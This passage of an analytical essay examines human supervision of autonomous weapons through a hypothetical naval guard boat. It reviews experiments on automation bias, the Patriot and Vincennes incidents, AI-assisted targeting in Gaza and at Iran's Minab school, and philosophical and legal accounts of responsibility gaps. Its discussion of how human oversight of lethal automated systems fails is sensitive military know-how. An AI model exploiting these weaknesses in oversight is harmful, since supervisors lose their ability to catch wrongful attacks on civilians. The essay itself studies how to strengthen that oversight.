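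Patriot crews made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when they shot down a British Tornado and then an American F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame both human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones went wrong, and the army's usual practice was to rely on the automated settings. Following a machine's output more than its reliability justifies is called automation bias.

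Britain's accident report on the Tornado shows that many choices contributed to the accident. The software's criteria for recognising a radar-seeking missile were broad enough to fit a Tornado returning to base. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew couldn't easily ask anyone with a wider view. The rules let them fire in self-defence. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

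Telling crews to trust the machine more would have helped on the *Vincennes* but made things worse in Iraq. Both crews lacked a quick way to tell whether the machine was right. The two inquiries are good evidence of how supervision fails, but they can't show how often it fails, because nobody opens an inquiry when an operator correctly declines to fire.

### Experiments with the public

Experiments can measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change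 their answer. The survey described the source of the advice as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was random, so it contradicted a person's first answer about half the time. Few people change an answer that an adviser has just confirmed, so they probably changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

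Respondents with a modest background in AI were the most likely to switch their answers on an algorithm's advice. With other factors held constant, the chance of switching was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with a modest amount and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that beginners know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. The estimate for the most knowledgeable group is based on few people, since only 25 respondents answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching also wasn't always a mistake, because half of the advice was right.

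Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to make simulated decisions about drone strikes. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The robot said that it could be wrong, but not that its opinions were random.

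In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in identifying targets fell from 72.1% at first to 53.8% when it disagreed. In a second experiment, online with 423 people, they reversed their answer 67.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. A humanlike appearance made little difference. People reversed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid robot and in 65.1% with a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box.

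A memory test is a poor model of targeting, and Holbrook and colleagues say they didn't intend it as one. Looking at the image for longer gave participants no more evidence, and they rated their initial confidence at only about 55 out of 100, so it was reasonable to want a second opinion. The experiment shows that people who are unsure and have no way to check will usually give way to the machine, even over a simulated killing. Participants were somewhat less likely to change a first answer of "civilians" than one of "enemies", which is the better way for a supervisor to err if the main worry is attacking fishermen.

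### Experiments with cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look gave the right answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

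Those percentages look small partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and background in AI. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but that description made almost no difference to the public.

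Training may explain the gap, but the study can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task in the practice rounds, getting 77% right against the public's 52%, which is barely better than chance. The gap persisted after the researchers allowed for this difference. But the public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets did, and people learned a lot about AI in those years.

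Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected the algorithm's correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that military training doesn't eliminate algorithm aversion. The 45% figure is probably much too high. The 236 cadets each did five of the easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included it. The researchers count 516, so their total seems to include the trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after seeing that the algorithm agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

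Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested whether people resist advice from a machine they have worked with for months. Sixty-two US military cadets spent three months in command exercises with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians would die in an imaginary war. The option with the fewest total deaths killed only civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again.

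Several of the cadets with robots wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, yet as a group they were swayed about as often as those with a human adviser. A navy therefore shouldn't use supervisors' stated trust in the boat to predict how often they will stop it. The groups were small, though, and the true difference between the effects of robot and human advice could be as much as about 25 percentage points in either direction. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether cadets would notice a machine's mistake.

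### From a survey to a six-hour watch

The guard boat's supervisor would work in very different conditions from the people in these experiments.

| | Aircraft surveys | Drone simulation | Guard boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the machine is wrong | About half the time | About half the time | About 1 fishing boat in 1,000 |
| Who judges first | The participant | The participant | The software |
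| Time to judge | 7 or 10 seconds for the first answer | As long as the participant likes | Possibly less than 50 seconds |
| Length of the task | About 12 minutes for the cadets | 12 trials | Six hours |
| Result of a mistake | None | None | Dead fishermen or a lost ship |

Real danger might make a supervisor more careful than a student filling in a survey for course credit. It might also make the supervisor frightened and hurried, as on the *Vincennes*, so it isn't obvious which way the absence of real stakes biases the results.

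A clearer problem is that the machine rarely makes mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people more often make errors by relying on automation when it is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. None of these experiments tested someone who had watched software label 999 vessels correctly before it got one wrong. The participants also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, which probably made them more independent than a supervisor who sees the label "attack craft" from the start. The aircraft surveys couldn't measure errors of omission. The boat's supervisor would make one by ignoring an attacker that the software had labelled as a fishing boat.

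The difference between these results would greatly change the number of wrongful attacks at the anchorage. Without a supervisor, the software would wrongly attack 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 fishing boats per watch. If the supervisor let 8% of those attacks go ahead, the rate at which cadets followed wrong advice, there would be one wrongful attack in 625 watches. If the supervisor let two-thirds go ahead, the rate at which Holbrook's online participants gave way, there would be one in 75. Neither number is a forecast, but the software is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the supervisor.

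A navy could test its supervisors by locking the gun, putting false labels on the screen and counting how many they catch, much as airports add images of imaginary weapons to X-ray scans. If supervisors stopped 27 of 30 false attacks, the true share they catch would probably lie between 73% and 98%. The test would slightly overstate their performance, because frequent planted errors keep people alert. The navy could also use planted errors to keep supervisors alert during real watches, as long as a planted label could never fire the gun.

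### AI-suggested targets in Gaza and Iran

Recent wars provide evidence about a related job, approving targets that AI has suggested to armed forces. Because people approved the targets, the weapons that hit them weren't autonomous. But the people approving them have to catch the same kind of mistake as the boat's supervisor, usually with more time.

In Gaza, Israel used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. Early reports said operators had only seconds to judge each person Lavender flagged. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The critics Regan describes put more weight on orders to strike quickly. It is well established that people approved the strikes, but much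 less clear how long they spent on each one, what other information they consulted and how often they refused. If commanders set the confidence threshold too low, more time would have helped only if operators could check information beyond the software's reasons for listing someone.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. People could spend longer than that checking each target, since many worked at once and analysts had listed some sites years earlier. The forces used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes how the system combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and ranks targets with the help of Anthropic's Claude model.

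Such software also reduces the number of people involved. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American unit that used Maven before the war needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller team is faster and cheaper, but fewer people could notice that a target looks wrong.

### What is known about the Minab school

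On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. In March, Military Times reported at least 168, citing United Nations and Iranian officials, and Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, put the number at 175 or more. The Los Angeles Times reported nearly 200 in June (*U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026) and more than 150, including at least 123 children, in September (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

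The outdated intelligence is the best-established part of the story. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a wall separated it from the compound by 2016, and the school had its own website. The Los Angeles Times reported that an American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but did so in a digital tool with no link to the official database for choosing targets. Analysts looked at the building several more times after that, but nobody corrected the database.

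The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation. Officials who took part told reporters that the order for an overwhelming attack had left too little time to finalise targets, that the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians, and that people had relied too much on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it. If both accounts are right, these staff expected Maven to do a check that Palantir considered the staff's job.

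Nobody outside the investigation knows exactly what part AI played. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, though Maven could have done so just by passing on what the database contained. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the public reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Former military officials have blamed the people who kept the data. More than 120 members of Congress asked in March whether a person had verified the target, and the public still has no official answer. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, which would fit Central Command's statement that people always do.

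Most of these accounts come from unnamed officials or from people with a reputation to protect, so they are weak evidence about how much the software was to blame. They are better evidence about whether human approval prevents mistakes, because if Petraeus is right, a person approved the strike that hit the school.

Extra approvals might not have saved the school either. Suppose three reviewers each catch nine wrong targets in ten. If they check against separate sources, only one wrong target in 1,000 gets past all of them. If all three consult the same outdated record, they will probably all fail to notice that a target is a school. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to control decisions that rely on AI.

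### The case for human judgement

People do stop wrongful killings, but these cases are hard to count because a refused strike leaves no wreckage to investigate. In the best-known example, which involved nuclear weapons, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided in 1983 that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radars didn't confirm the warning. Software that retaliated automatically could have started a war.

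In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) defends human judgement by describing a time when it failed. Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and the platoon's snipers and machine-gunners reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

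Ramos still thinks machines shouldn't make such decisions in close combat. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which from the whole situation. In Ramos's view, software only compares patterns of pixels, and more data or computing power won't turn that into judgement. Ramos would use AI to inform soldiers, and thinks a system that compared sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have prevented the mistake in 2009.

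The story supports that proposal better than it supports the claim about machines. Experienced people with good equipment misjudged the situation, and Ramos doesn't show that software would have done worse. Armed forces can also give soldiers and software the same scenes to test whether software can judge intent. AI is improving too quickly for anyone to be confident that it will always do this worse than soldiers.

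Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean. The guard boat's anchorage is at sea, but it is cluttered. A supervisor who has watched the anchorage for a month may know that the fishing fleet always races home at dusk, a pattern that a recogniser that examines one vessel at a time can't detect. The supervisor can also be useful without being very good at spotting mistakes. Scharre argues that a weapon that stops for approval before each attack has a natural fail-safe, because a person who misses the first error may still prevent the next.

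### Time, information, training and the right to refuse

Supervisors need enough time to act on what they see. Scharre notes that a person takes a while to realise that a machine is going wrong and to decide what to do, and that communications can add to the delay. Suppose the boat's gun has to fire before an attacker comes within 400 metres. If the boat first detects a craft at 1 km, and the craft is travelling at 40 knots, it covers the 600 metres in between in 29 seconds. If the software takes 3 seconds to label the craft and the radio link takes 2, the supervisor has 24 seconds, or 12 seconds per craft if two arrive together. The navy could gain time with a longer-range radar or by starting its warnings further out. If it can't do either, it shouldn't count the supervisor as a strong safeguard.

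It also matters what the boat does when the supervisor doesn't respond. A distracted supervisor endangers fishermen if the boat fires unless someone stops it, and endangers the supply ships if the boat waits for approval. If the supervisor misses one alert in ten but judges every other case perfectly, a boat that fires by default will still carry out one in ten of its wrongful attacks, while a boat that waits for approval will fail to fire on one attacker in ten. A navy might reasonably require approval on a quiet day and let the boat fire by default during an attack.

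The supervisor also needs information that doesn't depend on the software's classification. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) notes that the operator of a remote system perceives it only through an interface. If the boat's screen shows just a label and a confidence score, the supervisor has nothing independent to check them against. An unprocessed camera picture, a radio call to the vessel or a sailor with binoculars would help. Explanations of how the software reached its label are less reliable. Puscas warns that they complicate the interface, and Kahn and colleagues report that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. It may work better for the supervisor to identify the vessel before seeing the software's label, as participants did in the aircraft surveys, though this uses some of the 24 seconds.

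Training has to include the machine's mistakes. A Patriot crew that had practised with false alarms might have acted differently in the minute it had. A short introduction to AI may not be enough, because in the nine-country survey people with a modest background in AI followed its advice more than people with almost none. The boat's supervisors need to see examples of vessels it misidentifies, in the weather that causes those errors, and new examples after every update. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends changes to design and procedures alongside training, since even knowledgeable users can make obvious errors.

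Procedures matter because a supervisor may see a mistake and still not feel free to stop it. Kahn and colleagues point out that orders can tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the error comes from senior officers, not the operator's psychology. They also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. On a boat that fires by default, this discourages the supervisor from intervening, who could expect more blame for stopping the gun and letting an attacker through than for failing to stop it from firing on fishermen.

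The navy could weaken that incentive by promising not to punish a stop order that was reasonable on the evidence, even if the vessel turned out to be hostile. It could also count these orders. A supervisor who never stops the boat may have excellent software or may have given up checking, and the navy could tell which by planting errors and seeing whether the supervisor catches them.

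## Whether shared risk leaves anyone responsible

Suppose the supervisor doesn't stop the guard boat in time, and it sinks a fishing vessel and kills the crew. It seems harsh to blame the supervisor, who had 24 seconds and a screen showing the wrong label. But the commander never picked out that vessel, and the designers didn't know it existed. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can fairly be blamed, a problem known as the responsibility gap. Others think the same facts make several people responsible.

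### Sparrow's argument, step by step

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an uncrewed aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The aircraft hasn't made a mistake. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly stand trial for what the aircraft did:

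1. An army may use a type of weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers aren't responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict or control a weapon that learns from experience.
3. The commander isn't responsible, because orders influence such a weapon but don't determine what it does.
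4. The machine isn't responsible, because responsibility requires that punishment make sense, and nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
5. Nobody else is left, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

The first step rests on respect for the people killed. Sparrow thinks an army that takes no responsibility for killing its enemies treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Accidents can still happen for which nobody is to blame, but Sparrow objects to weapons that make this the normal result.

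The fourth step relies on a demanding standard for punishment. An army could damage or destroy a machine, but Sparrow counts this as punishment only if people who later learned that the machine was innocent would feel they had wronged it. A machine that met this standard would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but can't fully understand what they are doing. Their commanders don't control them, and it would be wrong to punish the children.

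The argument applies only weakly to the guard boat. Sparrow has in mind weapons that form and revise their own goals, and accepts that existing autonomous weapons are more like artillery, whose commander remains responsible for stray shells. The boat has no goals of its own. It applies labels it learned in training, and when it gets one wrong, that is a mistake rather than a crime. But the boat raises a more ordinary difficulty, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. So many people contributed to the death that it is hard to say who should answer for it.

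### Replies that deny a step

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny the third step, using Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them. Kony didn't control every shot, but he is plainly responsible for the killings. Anyone who gives a dangerous tool to someone who isn't competent to use it is likewise responsible for the resulting harm, such as a person who lets a learner drive off alone in their car. On this view, a commander who sends out an unreliable boat is responsible for the harm its unreliability causes.

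That reply works well when the commander is careless. It is less useful if trials have shown that the boat makes fewer mistakes than a human crew, since sending it out may then be the careful choice. For this case, Simpson and Müller deny part of the first step, because they think a weapon can be permissible even if some of the deaths it causes are nobody's fault.

They explain this with a bridge. Society decides how reliable a bridge has to be, weighing the cost of building it against the harm if it falls. They call the required reliability its tolerance level. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If someone drives a 7-ton truck over a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is to blame. But if the bridge collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, and a stronger one would have wasted money that people needed elsewhere,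 nobody is to blame. With a weapon, the regulator has to set the tolerance level high enough, the engineers have to meet it, and the commander has to stay within the stated limits. Even if they all do so, the weapon may kill a civilian without anyone being to blame. Its owner may still owe compensation, as a drug company may to a patient who suffers a known but rare side effect.

Investigators can't tell from one sinking whether the guard boat met its tolerance level. Suppose the navy requires no more than one wrongful attack per 10,000 passing fishing boats, and the guard boat sinks one vessel in its first 10,000 passes. A guard boat twice as dangerous as the navy allows would have a 41% chance of making no more than one wrongful attack in that time. Investigators would need records from many guard boats, or evidence of a particular fault, before they could say the engineers had failed.

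*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument on the grounds that it is incoherent to say a machine can make genuine decisions yet bear no responsibility for them. If that is right, a machine must be either a tool or a moral agent, and the boat is a tool. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* addresses the fourth step and considers punishing the machine. Even if punishing the boat made sense, it would do little for the fishermen's relatives, who would still want to know which people had sent it there.

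### Responsibility that people share

Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, denies the second and third steps. Miller argues that if politicians and commanders know, or should know, that a weapon is unpredictable and use it anyway, they are morally responsible for the wrongful deaths that follow. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller thus blames people for knowingly accepting the unpredictability that Sparrow treats as an excuse. Miller allows that there may still be a legal gap.

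In a longer article, Miller (2025) uses a drone strike to explain how responsibility is shared. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts study video of him, a commander orders the strike and an operator fires. Each does a different job, but they act together towards a shared end that none could achieve alone. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the result, so nobody can escape responsibility by pointing out that others were involved.

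This account fits the boat's commander, supervisor and maintainers, who all want to stop attackers without harming fishermen. It fits the supply chain less well, because someone who labelled pictures of ships years ago for a company that surveyed harbours wasn't acting jointly with the navy.

Miller thinks organisations can close some gaps in responsibility by redesigning jobs. The navy could require a particular officer to check before each watch that the commander's training matches the boat's software. If nobody checked, that officer would have failed in a duty that didn't exist before. Miller would also let courts hold a whole unit criminally liable for very serious harm, with heavier punishment for its commanders. That could be unfair to members who did their jobs properly, though Miller would define the unit as those who were jointly culpable, including those who failed to report a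 problem.

The duty also limits when anyone may use such a weapon. Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override, and permit some that a supervisor can stop. In the hardest case, there is a single fast attacker with civilians nearby, and the supervisor can physically stop the weapon but has no time to make a sound judgement. Miller thinks using the weapon could be justified in some of these cases, if a real attacker that got through would kill a massive number of civilians. The guard boat doesn't clearly meet that condition, because it protects supply ships with sailors on board.

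### Finding someone who understood

Since 2013 many campaigners and diplomats have asked for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) defines this control by two conditions, neither of which requires a person to approve every shot. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. The tracing condition requires that investigators be able to trace the system's actions to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who properly understood its abilities and the moral importance of using it.

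The earlier example went wrong because nobody met the tracing condition. The commander told fishermen to turn away if the boat approached, but an update then made it keep following vessels that turned. The designers understood the new behaviour but didn't know about the radio instruction, and the commander didn't know about the new behaviour, so nobody could see that the instruction had become dangerous. Before the watch began, the navy could have looked for someone who understood both. If it had a duty to look and didn't, somebody is at fault for the gap in understanding.

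Writers disagree about how much control is enough. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) contrasts Roff and Moyes, who want a person to deliberate about each attack, with Ekelhof, who finds that control in practice is spread across the process of planning and choosing targets. It also notes that no scored test with a pass mark exists for comparing systems. "Properly understood" is similarly vague, because a commander who has read one page about the boat understands it a little, and few will understand it as well as its designers do.

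*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders write directives before they deploy an autonomous system, so that moral and legal responsibility for its use is clear. For the boat, a directive might say what it must do if a vessel turns away, stops or raises a white flag. Investigators could then compare the directive with the boat's log, and writing it might have led the commander to ask what the current software does. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to keep three roles: a fail-safe who can prevent harm, an "accountability attractor" and someone who exercises moral agency. They think different weapons and uses need different amounts of control. Being the "accountability attractor" is risky, because a person can attract blame without having had much control.

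### The operator as a crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The operator is usually the person nearest to the accident and often had little control over it.

Elish's main historical example is the Three Mile Island accident. Less than two weeks afterwards, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made the accident worse by shutting off the emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, which they needed to know, and the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe that started the accident. The president's commission described these wider problems but also concluded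 that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident.

In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The company employed a safety driver to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided the next year that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They did charge the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

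These cases show that blame can fall on the operator, but they don't show that operators are usually innocent. The Uber driver had a duty to watch the road. Elish's idea is most useful as a warning about how organisations describe a supervisor's job. If the navy tells the public that a human can always stop the boat, people will ask why the human didn't. Few will know that the supervisor had 24 seconds, or that the navy had reason to expect automation bias.

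Researchers at the University of York have looked for a remedy in the safety case. In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and colleagues (2023) distinguish the duties of a job from causing harm, being legally liable and deserving blame. They also discuss the mental capacity to be responsible, which they assume machines lack. In their example, a car misses a stop sign and crashes, partly because someone mislabelled a picture in a database of more than 100,000 images. The people who compiled the database helped cause the crash, but never expected anyone to use it for something dangerous. The researchers think it might be fairer to blame the engineers who chose the database.

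They compared a standard method of safety analysis with the findings of the Uber investigation and found that the method left out several roles and causes. They therefore want safety cases to name each role, its duties and the risk those duties reduce. At the anchorage, a safety case claiming that "the supervisor stops nine wrongful attacks in ten" would also have to identify who makes sure that the supervisor is rested, trained on the current software and able to see an unprocessed picture. If the supervisor failed, investigators could check whether those other people had done their jobs.

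A detailed safety case can also protect the people who wrote it. Ryan Conmy and colleagues expect engineers who follow good practice to be less exposed to blame. That is fair if good practice was adequate, but this protection could encourage engineers to set themselves duties that are easy to meet and leave the difficult ones to the supervisor.

### Oversight before, during and after use

Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, doubts that meaningful human control is enough. People in different fields mean different things by "control", and the literature on these weapons offers no consistent, usable version of the concept. Engineers and soldiers also usually mean the ability to cause or prevent an outcome directly, which nobody has once a weapon is beyond recall. This last objection would apply to the guard boat only if it lost radio contact,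 for example because an enemy jammed the signal.

Verdiesen and colleagues therefore propose a wider framework of oversight, arranged as a grid. Its technical level covers the machine, its socio-technical level the people who use it, and its governance level the institutions that supervise them. The examples below combine existing Dutch military practice with the boat.

| Level | Before use | During use | After use |
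|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The UN or NATO issues a mandate for the mission | No independent institution monitors the weapon | The government reports to parliament on the mission |
| Socio-technical | Commanders set the rules of engagement and the boat's box | The supervisor watches and can stop the boat; a weapon beyond recall has nobody in this role | The unit reports each use of the weapon, and military police pass the report to prosecutors |
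| Technical | Staff enter the permitted target type and the weapons control order | The software compares what its sensors detect with its instructions | Staff assess what the boat hit and what damage it did |

The gap in the governance row exists for other weapons too. The Dutch forces have a careful process for choosing targets, but they run it themselves. An outside body could hardly intervene in an encounter that lasts less than a minute, but it might notice over several weeks that supervisors had almost stopped sending stop orders.

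The grid also helps explain why an inquiry might fail. Investigators may not be able to recover the reasons for the boat's choice from its software. The log may be complete, but the supervisor may lack the training to interpret it. Or everyone involved may be able to explain what happened, but no institution requires them to. The navy would need better logs for the first problem, better training for the second and an inquiry with legal powers for the third.

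### What the law requires of each role

A supervisor who mistakenly lets the boat sink a fishing vessel has probably not committed a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, prosecutors normally have to prove intent and knowledge. A supervisor who honestly believed the vessel was an attack craft didn't intend to attack civilians. The supervisor may still be liable for negligence under national military law. A supervisor who saw nets on deck and deliberately let the gun fire would be in far more serious trouble.

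Commanders have a duty to prevent crimes by the people under their command and to punish those who commit them. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty if they knew or should have known about such crimes and didn't take reasonable measures. This duty is hard to apply to the boat because the boat can't commit a crime. If the supervisor hasn't committed one either, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent.

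The commander's own duty to take precautions matters more. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, discuss a hypothetical case from the British defence ministry's science laboratory, in which a commander follows an AI system's advice and kills an excessive number of civilians. In its commentary, the ministry asks whether the commander or the developers were responsible. Sari and Evans think the commander almost certainly broke the law by relying on the system, apparently without good reason to think it worked lawfully. Commanders may rely on other people's expertise instead of testing software themselves, but they need grounds to believe it works lawfully and must consider other reasonably available information. The guard boat's commander could therefore be at fault for not asking whether the software had changed.

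A state is responsible when its armed forces break the law of armed conflict, and it may owe compensation, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. This may not help after an honest and reasonable mistake, because the attack may not have broken the law. Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states responsible for harm from autonomous weapons. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, her reason is that no individual acts with the intent that criminal law requires. A foreign fisherman's family would still need a court or government willing to take up the claim.

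The law of armed conflict places few direct duties on suppliers. Sari and Evans explain that private companies aren't parties to the Geneva Conventions and needn't make products that comply with them. In Britain, an employee who helps someone commit a grave breach, such as knowingly launching an attack that will cause excessive civilian harm, can be guilty of aiding it. The government can also refuse an export licence if there is a clear risk that a buyer will use the product for serious violations. Both rules concern the weapon's use, which may come years after the important design decisions.

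The legal review of new weapons has a similar gap. It doesn't cover a company that develops a weapon independently of government, and it doesn't prohibit a state from developing or owning a weapon that it couldn't lawfully use. A company may therefore spend years on a product before government lawyers find a serious problem. Sari and Evans want the ministry to tell industry early what the law requires. They point out that the ministry's AI directive, JSP 936, has almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions and three on legal ones.

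### A supplier that wanted limits on use

Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

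The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

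The supplier and the government both have serious arguments. A designer may know better than any officer where a model fails, and Anthropic had warned that its technology wasn't ready for fully autonomous weapons. But a government at war has good reason to fear a supplier that could change or restrict a model its forces depend on, and voters can't remove the supplier's directors.

The dispute also affects who is to blame if something goes wrong. Sparrow thinks that designers who clearly disclose a weapon's limitations pass responsibility for those limitations to whoever uses the weapon anyway. A government that rejects both a supplier's warning and its limits on use has a weak case for blaming the supplier when the predicted failure happens. The supplier would still be responsible for faults it had hidden or should have found. A contract could reflect this by requiring the supplier to report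 known weaknesses promptly, without letting it switch anything off during a battle.

### Who would answer for one sinking

Suppose the updated boat kills three fishermen who turned away as instructed and then came back for their nets. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that such mistakes usually result from a chain of human and machine errors, so accountability has to cover the whole socio-technical system. The table applies this approach to the hypothetical sinking, assuming nobody meant to attack civilians.

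| Role | What they knew | What they controlled | What they accepted | What they could be punished for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers, who work for the supplier | The boat now follows vessels that turn away | The new behaviour and the notes that came with it | No risk formally | Hiding a known danger or ignoring required practice |
| Testers | The new software mislabels no more vessels than before | Which encounters they tested | That the evidence was good enough | Skipping a required test or misreporting a result |
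| Maintainers | An update had arrived | Whether they told the commander | Their duty to load it correctly | Breaking a rule to pass on the notes, if there was one |
| Commander | How the old software behaved | The box, the radio instruction and whether to use the boat | The risk as it was before the update | Failing to take feasible precautions, such as asking about changes |
| Supervisor | The label and whatever else the screen showed | The stop order, for 24 seconds | The duty to watch | Negligence, if a competent supervisor would have stopped the boat |
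| Senior officers | Updates came more often than training | Training, staffing and the timing of updates | The arrangement as a whole, if a duty holder signed for it | Neglecting a duty to keep training up to date |
| The state | What its officials knew | The navy, its budget and its rules | The decision to use such weapons | Nobody can imprison a state, but it may owe compensation |

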